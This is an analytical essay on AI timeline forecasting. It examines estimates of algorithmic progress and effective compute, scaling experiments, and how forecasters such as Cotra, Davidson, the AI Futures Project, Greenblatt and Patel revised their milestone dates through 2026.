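If algorithms keep improving at the faster rate, the milestone is 2 years away under both explanations. If the improvement was a single lucky discovery, it is 2.7 years away. The forecaster can't determine from one score which of these is true.

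Outsiders often don't know the physical compute either. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, for example, scored 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend on its own version of the ECI. That trend rose 13.6 points a year, so the model was about five months ahead of it.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several explanations for the jump. It could be chance, or Anthropic catching up after lagging on the index. Anthropic could have increased training compute by an unusual amount. Models could be learning general skills that will keep progress on long tasks accelerating, or AI could have made Anthropic's researchers much more productive.

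Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which Todd takes as a sign that it is about five times as large. If the ECI rises by 15 points a year while effective compute grows by 1.2 OOM, each OOM adds about 12 points. A fivefold increase in compute would then add about 9 points, enough to explain the whole jump with no change in the algorithms or the threshold.

Another analysis, *over eight months of progress in two*, found no reliable compute estimates to test whether scale was the cause. It notes that if scale was the cause, later models may return to a slower pace. Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was within about a point of the old trend. This is some evidence against a lasting speed-up in research, but Opus 4.7 was less capable than Mythos Preview, so its result is only weak evidence about the company's best methods.

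### Why estimates of algorithmic progress disagree

The best-known estimate is that algorithms improve about threefold a year. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to data on hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Epoch AI now gives the estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year. The estimate covers pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, but not anything developers do to the model afterwards.

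The fit assumes that all companies had equally good algorithms at any one time. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) points out that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, in which case the fit would attribute to data some gains that came from algorithms. But a rough comparison with controlled experiments suggested the opposite, that the fit attributes too little to data and so overstates the rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of about nine. Dividing a threefold annual gain by nine, in orders of magnitude, would leave only about 13% a year.

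Aaron Scher got much higher figures in 2025 by measuring how quickly developers catch up with an existing capability. He picked a score on a combined benchmark index, found the least training compute anyone had used to reach it by each date, and fitted a line to the results. Across different scores, the required compute fell by a median of 16-fold a year and a weighted average of nearly 60-fold.

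With only a handful of models on each line, this method can produce absurd results. One of Scher's lines gave a 30,000-fold gain per year. Epoch AI describes another case, in which OpenAI's GPT-5 roughly matched xAI's Grok 4 about a month later with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to 5^12, or more than 200 million-fold, in a year. Scher's overall guess was 20-fold per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

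Catching up should be faster than leading, partly because developers can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps followers, but it requires a larger model that already exists. The rate of catching up is therefore too high to use as the growth of A(t) in a forecast about the most capable model. Scher's data also include improvements from later training stages, and developers of recent models may have tuned them to the benchmarks.

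A forecaster who adopts the 60-fold figure without refitting the threshold can greatly underestimate the wait. Suppose the forecaster has fitted a threshold 5 OOM away, assuming that physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Combined growth is then 1.18 OOM a year, and the wait is 4.2 years. Replacing threefold with 60-fold raises growth to 2.48 OOM a year and cuts the wait to 2 years. But if algorithms had been improving that fast, each OOM must have added less capability than the forecaster thought. Refitting the curve would put the threshold 10.5 OOM away, and the wait would again be 4.2 years.

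In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions produced the measured gains. They trained small models, with up to 29 million parameters, using both old and new methods. Most inventions gave less than a twofold improvement, and their gains overlapped. The separate gains multiply to a 21.7-fold improvement, but all the changes together produced only a 7.9-fold one.

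The exception was the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, whose advantage grows with compute. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this advantage to 2023 training runs and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or about 2.1-fold a year. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of the gain came from two changes that matter more at larger scale, the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training data, which researchers worked out in 2022.

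Both changes happened once, but they can look like steady progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes a hypothetical in which developers switched to the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute until 2025. If the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold over that range of compute, the usual statistical method would show a tenfold improvement in algorithms, even though nobody had improved them since 2018.

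The measured rate therefore depends on the starting point. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large modern models that all use the same methods. The models' algorithms appear to improve by 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but not at all when compared with a standard Transformer.

These results are extrapolated from experiments that used less than about 10^18 FLOP, at least four orders of magnitude below the training runs they are meant to explain. The experiments also left out most improvements in data and all reinforcement learning. The results still suggest that some of what forecasters call algorithmic progress would stop if compute stopped growing.

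### Experiments that could separate the readings

Ordinary releases don't help distinguish the steep-curve account from the fast-algorithms account, because both predict 15 more points every year. A better test is to train models with the same methods at several sizes, so that only compute changes. Two such models 2 OOM apart in compute should differ by 30 points if the curve is steep and by 20 if algorithms are fast. If each score has a standard error of 2 points, this pair would typically give odds of about 500 to one in favour of the correct account.

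Ho and colleagues used this method on three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each. The best models from all developers had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on their capability scale. The table shows what each family implies for an end level 1.65 units away, which is three years of progress at that pace:

| Family that sets the slope | Units per OOM | Annual gain from algorithms | Distance (OOM) | Years if compute stops growing |
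|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.41 | 5-fold | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.46 | 4-fold | 3.6 | 6.3 |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.28 | 20-fold | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The real data closely resemble the invented example. All three slopes fit the same three-year wait, but they imply thresholds from 3.6 to 6.0 OOM away. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. Their central estimate is that algorithms improve sixfold a year, with intervals for the separate families ranging from 1-fold to 50-fold. They also assume that better algorithms raise b and leave k unchanged, because they had too little data to test whether the gains depend on scale.

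*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) reports a similar analysis of LLaMA 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, using time horizons to measure capability. Over about 4 orders of magnitude of training compute, the logarithm of the horizon rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, with similar slopes in both families. Most of the horizons were estimated from benchmark scores. The slope implies that algorithms improve about 3.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 2-fold to 37-fold). LLaMA 3.1 therefore contributes to a high estimate on one capability scale and a moderate one on another.

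The other kind of experiment reruns old methods with more compute than developers originally used. This can show whether an old model would have improved as much with scale as its successors did. In September 2026, Patel and Han, in *pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined publicly known training methods from each year between 2019 and 2025 with public datasets from the same years. They trained models using 10^17 to 10^19 FLOP and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

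At the largest size, newer data cut the compute needed for a given score 12-fold over the period, and newer training methods cut it 3.7-fold. Together they cut it about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year, well below Epoch AI's threefold a year. Patel and Han think their experiment probably missed gains that appear only at larger scale. But careful data selection may matter more for small models, which have little capacity for useless data.

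Their largest runs used more than seven orders of magnitude less compute than Grok 4. Nobody has published a rerun of old methods anywhere near the size of a leading model, and few public model families come in several sizes. AI companies presumably know the slope of their own curves much better, since they can test a method at several sizes before committing to a large run.

### Time horizons if compute slows

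The table of changed trends assumed that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when compute slows. Whitfill and colleagues make the opposite assumption. In their model, what limits algorithmic progress is compute for experiments, not the number of researchers. The time horizon Y depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

X is the compute for experiments, λ determines how much extra experiments help, and β has the same role as in Kwa's model. If X grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of X. Assuming that compute for training and compute for experiments grow together, this gives

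growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where all growth rates are logarithmic and γ is the slope of log horizon against log effective compute. Time horizons and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025, so γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth of compute halves the growth of time horizons. Letting human researchers contribute as well changes this only slightly, to a fall of about 45%.

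Whitfill and colleagues then applied the model to OpenAI's spending plans from 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% reliability arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, it arrives seven years later than it would if the trend continued. More distant milestones are delayed longer, as with the spending slowdown discussed earlier.

The delays are even longer if the curve flattens at high compute, as the Llama and Qwen data weakly suggest. The delay to a one-week horizon is then seven years instead of two.

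Those dates have already proved too late, since METR's November 2026 update put the best models' time horizon at about a working week. The pace is also hard to reconcile with horizon growth being strictly proportional to compute growth. In the data of Whitfill and colleagues, OpenAI's compute and its time horizons had grown at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold a year. Spending at OpenAI and Anthropic has been growing three- to fourfold a year, which with cheaper chips means four- to sixfold growth in compute. If the new measurements are comparable with the old ones, something besides the quantity of compute has made horizons grow faster.

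If the proportional rule did hold, the steep-curve and fast-algorithms accounts would give the same forecast even after a slowdown. In both, physical compute grows by 0.5 OOM a year while scores rise by 15 points, so the remaining 60 points require 2 OOM of physical compute. If compute grew half as fast, reaching the milestone would take 8 years instead of 4 in both accounts, and if it stopped growing, progress would eventually stop too. The forecasts differ only to the extent that algorithms can improve without more compute.

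That matters most for forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the software-only singularity that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about, in which progress keeps accelerating on fixed hardware. This acceleration requires AI to become able to do more research tasks and to do more work per unit of compute on the tasks it can already do. It occurred in 49% of simulations overall, in none of the fifth with the slowest efficiency gains, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

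Learning the rate of efficiency progress alone would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the acceleration happens, more than learning all the other inputs together would. Existing estimates of that rate differ by an order of magnitude. Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it can't be used to test whether the bottleneck that Whitfill and colleagues assume would prevent the acceleration.

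### Whether effective compute is one quantity

All these calculations treat training compute as a single number. The AI Futures Project, whose model depends on effective compute, wrote in 2026 that the idea of a "single scalar that determines capability seems increasingly fraught".

Reinforcement learning is one reason, because developers now have to divide training compute between it and pretraining, and models with the same total can differ because of the split. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) compared 400 ways of dividing each budget for models of several sizes. The best share for reinforcement learning rose with the total budget. Reinforcement learning contributed more directly to first-attempt accuracy, while the chance of at least one correct answer in several attempts depended more on pretraining. Which of two models has more effective compute may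 therefore depend on how many attempts the test allows.

OpenAI's recent models show how hard it is to tell faster algorithms from a lower threshold. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI focused on the later stages of training a smaller model. Yet Ho and colleagues give GPT-5 a capability score of 2.65 and GPT-4.5 a score of 2.09, a gap equal to about a year of normal progress. In their equation, the whole gain has to count as an increase in b, the quality of the algorithms.

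Some of that gain comes from compute that the equation leaves out. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, so each run uses much more compute. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. At threefold a year, that is about two years of algorithmic progress. A forecaster who extrapolates this gain as algorithmic progress assumes that developers will keep finding equally large gains, or that users will keep paying for longer and longer answers.

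*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates from the prices of open models that algorithms cut the cost of inference, or running a trained model, about threefold each year for the same performance. A company can make a model cheaper to run without making the next one cheaper to train, so this estimate doesn't confirm Epoch AI's matching threefold figure for pretraining. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* attributes most of the fall in inference costs to distillation.

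Measuring effective compute also requires a definition of equal capability, and one model can be ahead of another on some kinds of tasks and behind on others. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an overall ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an overall ECI of 164. On software engineering alone, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164. A forecaster interested in automating programming would say Fable 5.1 had more effective compute, while one interested in general capability would say GPT-6 Astra did.

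The AI Futures Project has responded by showing the ECI instead of effective compute by default on its website. Its model still uses effective compute but converts it to the ECI with a linear formula that matches the index's current level and growth. A forecast in ECI points depends on how many points remain and how fast the score will rise. The model's threshold in FLOP no longer measures how large a training run the milestone would take, because developers could reach the same score with a smaller run and more reinforcement learning or longer reasoning.

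## What has moved published forecasts

Forecasters who publish a new date often explain what changed their minds, and their explanations offer a test of how much near-term observations reveal about the threshold θ. If observations mainly constrain input trends, measurements should mostly have led forecasters to revise their estimates of growth rates, while revisions to the threshold should have come from judgement, a new model or a different milestone. A forecaster who learned from a test of AI's abilities how much more effective compute was needed would be a counterexample.

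### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In 2022, two years after finishing her report, Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040. Her probability that it would arrive by 2036 rose from 15% to 35%, which multiplies the odds by

(0.35/0.65) / (0.15/0.85) ≈ 3

Cotra's own calculation implies that everything she saw and thought in those two years was about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

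She listed her reasons roughly in order of importance, starting with a lower bar for transformative AI. In 2020 she had pictured a model that could do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most AI research would be enough, because that would soon produce AI that could do the rest. If developers were ten years from building an AI scientist and then got AI that made them ten times as fast, they would need only one more year. One reader objected that this treats human labour as the main bottleneck, when many experiments are limited by compute.

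Second, she decided that the first transformative models did not have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person, since a coding model trained on short tasks might speed up AI research enough to be transformative. She had previously assumed that they would need this ability, which would require training on tasks that take hours. She had seen little evidence that such training had come to need less compute. By her rule of H × 10^30 FLOP, shortening the effective horizon H from three hours to one second lowers the threshold by 4 OOM, or ten years of growth at 0.4 OOM a year. The actual effect was smaller because she moved only part of the weight to shorter horizons.

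Cotra put surprising results further down her list of reasons for changing her forecast. Progress on several benchmarks had been faster than forecasters predicted, which she took as some reason to expect earlier dates, though she was unsure how strong a reason it was. A reader noted that the best scores on the two benchmarks that mattered most here came from fairly simple techniques combined with massive compute. Cotra had also expected companies to make more commercial use of language models than they did, and she took this as a reason to expect slightly later dates.

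The most precise correction on the list was to an input, the number of FLOP a dollar bought in 2020, which Cotra had underestimated by a factor of nearly ten. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, that correction alone moves the forecast date more than two years earlier.

One measurement did bear directly on the threshold, but people disagreed about whether it implied a higher or lower one. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that developers should increase training data in proportion to a model's size, faster than Cotra had assumed. She had set the model's size by comparison with the brain, so needing more data raised her threshold. A reader replied that developers could still train models the old way, so a better method could only reduce the compute they needed. Who is right depends on whether the threshold refers to a model of a given size or to a given level of performance.

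### Faster inputs and a lower threshold in Davidson's model

A 2025 update of Davidson's model shows most clearly how much each kind of change matters, because it reports the effect of two changes separately:

| Change to the model | Full automation of the economy |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth of inputs | late 2034 |
| Lower threshold | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The first change raised the assumed growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold to about 12-fold a year, based on Epoch AI's data. The second lowered the threshold from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Together they moved the date by eleven years. Their separate effects depend on the order in which we make the changes, because a lower threshold saves less time when compute grows faster. The threshold accounts for eight of the eleven years if we change it first and six if we change it second, so in either order it moved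 the date more than the inputs did.

To get the new threshold, the author judged that the best models of late 2024, at about 10^27 FLOP of effective compute, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, and kept Davidson's distance of 6 OOM between automating 1% of tasks and automating all of them. The evidence for the 2.5% included interviews with AI researchers and METR's tests, in which models matched researchers working for about 30 minutes on one set of tasks and about four hours on another. None of this evidence gives a percentage, and the author admitted that the figure was "hard to ground empirically".

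The exact percentage hardly matters, because a share of 1% would have raised the threshold by only 0.4 OOM, to about 5 × 10^32 FLOP. Most of the fall comes from treating the models of 2024 as already on the automation curve, which begins at 10^30 FLOP in Davidson's central case, and from moving the whole curve down to fit. With the same observations, the author could instead have kept the threshold at 10^36 FLOP and stretched the curve, which would have left 9 OOM to go instead of 5.3.

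The author calls the change to the inputs uncontroversial and the change to the threshold debatable. That seems right, because anyone can check the growth rates against later data, while the threshold change depends on a judgement about 2024 models. A forecaster who rejects that judgement gets a forecast of late 2034.

### Later in December 2025, earlier in April 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to show different causes at work. Its December 2025 model put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, the scenario it had published that April. The AI Futures Project attributes more of this change to better modelling than to new evidence. For the larger figure of five years, using Lifland's parameters, it gives this breakdown:

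| Cause | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less speed-up from AI before coding is fully automated | about 2 years |
| New parameter estimates, mostly for time horizons | about 1 year |
| Slower projected growth of compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Counting compute for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year |

The old model did not account for improvements becoming harder to find, and a bug made it overstate how much AI would help before the milestone. Correcting these mistakes moved the forecast date by about two years without any new evidence about AI. Slower progress in time horizons than the old model had projected accounts for only about 0.6 years.

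New data mattered more in the next revision. In December, Kokotajlo had said he would move his forecast earlier if time horizons kept growing at their current pace. They did, and *Q1 2026 timelines update* reports that his median for an Automated Coder went from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

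A simple exponential roughly reproduces his revision. In April 2026, late 2029 was about 43 months away. With doublings every 4 months instead of 5.5, the wait falls to 31 months. Cutting the required horizon to a third removes 1.6 doublings, or another 6 months. About two thirds of the 18-month change therefore came from a measured trend and one third from judgement about the required horizon. Lifland, who shortened his doubling time to 4.5 months, moved his forecast from early 2032 to mid-2030.

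This shows that capability results can change a forecast a good deal. But a doubling time provides no evidence about which horizon is long enough. Kokotajlo had to judge that from what Opus 4.6 could do, and he decided that a one-year horizon would be enough.

Cotra also made a shorter-term forecast in January 2026, when the best model had a 50% time horizon of about five hours. She predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. Although the confidence interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, Cotra called her software engineering forecasts much too conservative in March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). By November, the best models had reached about a working week, roughly her 80th percentile.

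Most forecasters underestimated the speed of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters underestimated its speed the most. AI experts did so by less, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. Todd correctly predicted that the main drivers of progress would keep working, but his figures for what models would be able to do by the end of 2026 were too low. Correcting these underestimates of speed brings the milestone closer at any compute threshold.

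### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also checks how fast events are moving compared with its scenario. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By August the project's estimate had risen to between 70% and 90%, after more data and the removal of some old predictions. The February grades cover quite different things:

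| Prediction | What it concerns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Companies' total compute | input | mostly on pace |
| Largest training run | input | probably no larger than GPT-4.5 |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software | capability | 74.5% in mid-2025 instead of 85% |
| Time horizon at 80% success | capability | 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | capability | far behind |
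| OpenAI's annualised revenue | business | about $20 billion instead of $18 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation | business | $500 billion in October 2025 instead of June |

The input predictions were fairly accurate, although nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest training run. The capability predictions varied much more in accuracy. The SWE-bench score started at 72% and rose by less than a fifth of the predicted amount. Progress on the time horizon has two grades because the scenario's published graph contained an error. It was on pace compared with a central run of the intended model but a third slower than the published curve.

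The speed-up of AI research is the item closest to the milestone, and it fell furthest short. One critic pointed out that it stood at only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. Much of the shortfall arose because the forecasters later lowered their estimate of the speed-up at the scenario's start, so the figure reflects both slow progress and a corrected baseline.

The AI Futures Project turns a pace into a date by assuming that events will follow the scenario at a different speed. An Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the predicted pace, and in early 2028 at 60%. Grading can correct the speed, but the Automated Coder's place in the sequence remains an assumption. A company could match every prediction about compute, benchmarks and revenue up to that point and still need human engineers. Kokotajlo gave the method little weight in August, moving his date one month earlier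 because of it.

He changed almost nothing else. The project had added coding uplift and revenue as ways to set the threshold, but the forecast dates hardly moved.

### METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic

The project revised its forecasts again less than three months later, after METR examined whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks on the assessment. They looked at internal results for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing and surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and that faster growth in training compute did not explain this. They tentatively estimated that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

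Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, translate this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI, which is 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.7). Even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. Speeding up progress 1.7-fold is also a much bigger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

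The revision concerns the Superhuman AI Researcher, a later milestone than the Automated Coder. It is reached when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of reaching it before 2029. In November, he and all his co-authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

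Simulations by Lifland and colleagues are the best counterexample so far to the claim that near-term observations leave the threshold uncertain. The claim holds only if growth is nearly the same whether the threshold is low or high, which stops being true once AI does much of the research. Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In a typical one, AI already had the research judgement of a median human researcher by September. Their median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027, and it was later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May.

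Several simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They are not fully independent, since some use the same estimate of acceleration or surveys of the same company's staff. The forecasters tried to find out why their model had been wrong but reached no strong conclusion. They know that AI sped up research more than they expected but not which parameter to change, which matters for dates beyond the next year or so.

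The measurement is uncertain. METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4-fold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives an overall range of about 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration at each end of that range, the speed-up due to AI is between 1.2 and 2.4. The lower figure is no higher than the speed-up the forecasters had used for May.

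Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, first endorsed the findings but later raised two objections to how people used them. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the main cause, but compute for experiments may also have driven the acceleration. To the extent that it did, the doubling reflects an input the company bought. Tadepalli also argues that the findings concern only the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. People who expect that milestone much later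 often think a lack of data from other fields will hold AI back, and faster research at Anthropic doesn't test this.

The second objection seems stronger. METR's estimate is unusually direct evidence for a forecast about automating AI research, even with its wide range, but it adds no information about the gap between one milestone and the next, which a forecast about the whole economy also needs.

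### Greenblatt and easily checked software

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had thought there were fairly good arguments for expecting very fast progress in 2025, especially on programming tasks that are easy to check. By August he had seen only a moderate increase. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time for time horizons at about 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 over the longer run. Companies had greatly increased reinforcement learning and trained several models much larger than GPT-4, but neither had caused a very large jump.

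In early 2026, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), he raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. Part of the increase comes from using a slightly weaker milestone. For the stricter milestone he gives perhaps 26%, and the rise from 15% to 26% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.

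Greenblatt was most surprised by how well models did on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. He had expected their time horizon on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks, but it seemed to be about 20 times as long. He estimated that the time horizon at 50% success was between a month and several years. A model can write its own tests for such a task, run them, fix what fails and repeat this many times. An occasional bad decision does little harm because the tests reveal it.

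He tried this on two projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 years. The models completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them, though the code was poor. On a difficult AI research task, the same setup made between a few days and a little over a week of progress. The task required improving something that people had already optimised well, and the models mostly made small adjustments instead of finding good ideas.

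Greenblatt drew conclusions about how far AI still had to go. The tasks looked hard to him, so he concluded that AI was more capable overall than he had thought. The time horizon on these tasks seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, and this had begun earlier than he expected. He also thought such models might speed up AI research directly. He didn't calculate a new compute threshold, and his median date for a weak form of automated AI research was still early 2031.

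He distinguishes three kinds of tasks: those a model can easily check by itself, those developers can check during training but the model can't easily check while working, and those that are hard to check at all. He thinks performance drops most between the first group and the second. He puts most AI research outside the first group, because finding out whether a new training method works often means paying for a large training run.

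To use expensive experiments well, a model needs good judgement about which ones to run. In early 2026, Greenblatt thought that, at the rate AI was then improving, it was at least several years from matching top experts in this. In August, the AI Futures Project reported preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts in research judgement. This suggests that AI's judgement improved faster than he expected, but the test again used tasks with verifiable answers.

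### Patel and the results in mathematics

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made a larger revision in November. A year earlier, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) had called himself "moderately bearish in the short term". He argued that companies were teaching models one skill at a time, such as using a web browser or Excel, and that this would make little sense if they were close to building AI that learns as people do.

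Earlier in 2026, Patel would still have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and to match or exceed the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel was especially impressed by AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023 it could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 it solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in 88 hours. Toby Ord, a philosopher, had pointed out that proving things is only part of mathematics, and that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and that AI research needs them less because mathematicians want to understand their subject, whereas AI companies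 mostly want to know whether a method makes training more efficient. For example, he argued that researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier by combining ideas they already had.

This argument does not measure how much additional effective compute AI research requires. The results in mathematics show that models are very good at well-defined problems with checkable answers. Patel then argues that this ability is enough to automate AI research, which would soon produce everything else. Cotra's largest revision in 2022 also came from deciding that a less demanding kind of AI would be sufficient.

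Patel still thinks today's models lack basic learning abilities. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he rejects the idea that a model like GPT-6 could already do all white-collar work. His new date therefore depends heavily on AI research being easier to automate than most other jobs.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how hard results are to check. A computer can check a formal proof with little compute, but testing a new training method may need an expensive run. Patel is right that companies don't need a theory of why a method works, but they have to choose which of many plausible methods to test at full scale, and proving theorems gives a model little practice at that.

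Evidence from inside AI companies is mixed. METR's finding at Anthropic suggests that the skills carry over to some extent, although it too relies mostly on well-defined tasks. But Naam found that the original *AI 2027* scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI could complete at OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 110.

Patel also cites Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If we put these figures into Kwa's logistic curve, the share reaches 99% around June 2027. Kwa's own estimates for 2025 implied that this would take another 5.8 years. The results differ largely because the two sets of figures measure different things. Kwa thought AI could already do at least a quarter of the work in January, when Anthropic would have said it led almost none. The curve is also very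 sensitive to small errors in the February figure, because that figure is so close to zero.

Two weeks after his essay, Patel interviewed Erdil, whose median for full automation was still 2040.

The table lists the revisions by date. "Measured" includes estimates with wide margins of error, and "judged" means the forecaster chose the new value without a direct measurement.

| Forecast | What prompted the change | What moved | Effect | Kind of step |
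|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2022 | rethinking which abilities are needed; corrected hardware prices | milestone and threshold lower; starting compute higher | median from 2050 to 2040 | mostly judged, with a change of milestone |
| Davidson's model, 2025 | Epoch AI's data on compute and algorithms | growth from 2.5-fold to 12-fold a year | 2040 to late 2034 | measured |
| Davidson's model, 2025 | view that 2024 models could automate 2.5% of AI research | threshold from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP | 2040 to 2032 | judged |
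| Lifland, December 2025 | errors and omissions in the old model | speed-up from AI; growth of inputs | 3 to 5 years later | mainly a change of model |
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | new time horizons; experience with Opus 4.6 | doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months; required horizon from 3 years to 1 | late 2029 to mid-2028 | about two thirds measured, one third judged |
| Greenblatt, early 2026 | very large software tasks completed | general capability and expected speed | about 15% to just under 30% by the end of 2028 | judged from observed results, with a slightly weaker milestone |
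| Kokotajlo, August 2026 | uplift, revenue and the grading of *AI 2027* | methods for setting the threshold | hardly any | change of model |
| Kokotajlo, November 2026 | METR's estimate of acceleration at Anthropic | speed-up from AI and closeness to automated research | from even odds before 2029 to probably 2027 | measured, then interpreted through a model |
| Patel, November 2026 | results in mathematics; acceleration at AI companies | abilities needed to automate research | from most of a decade or more to 2030 | judged |
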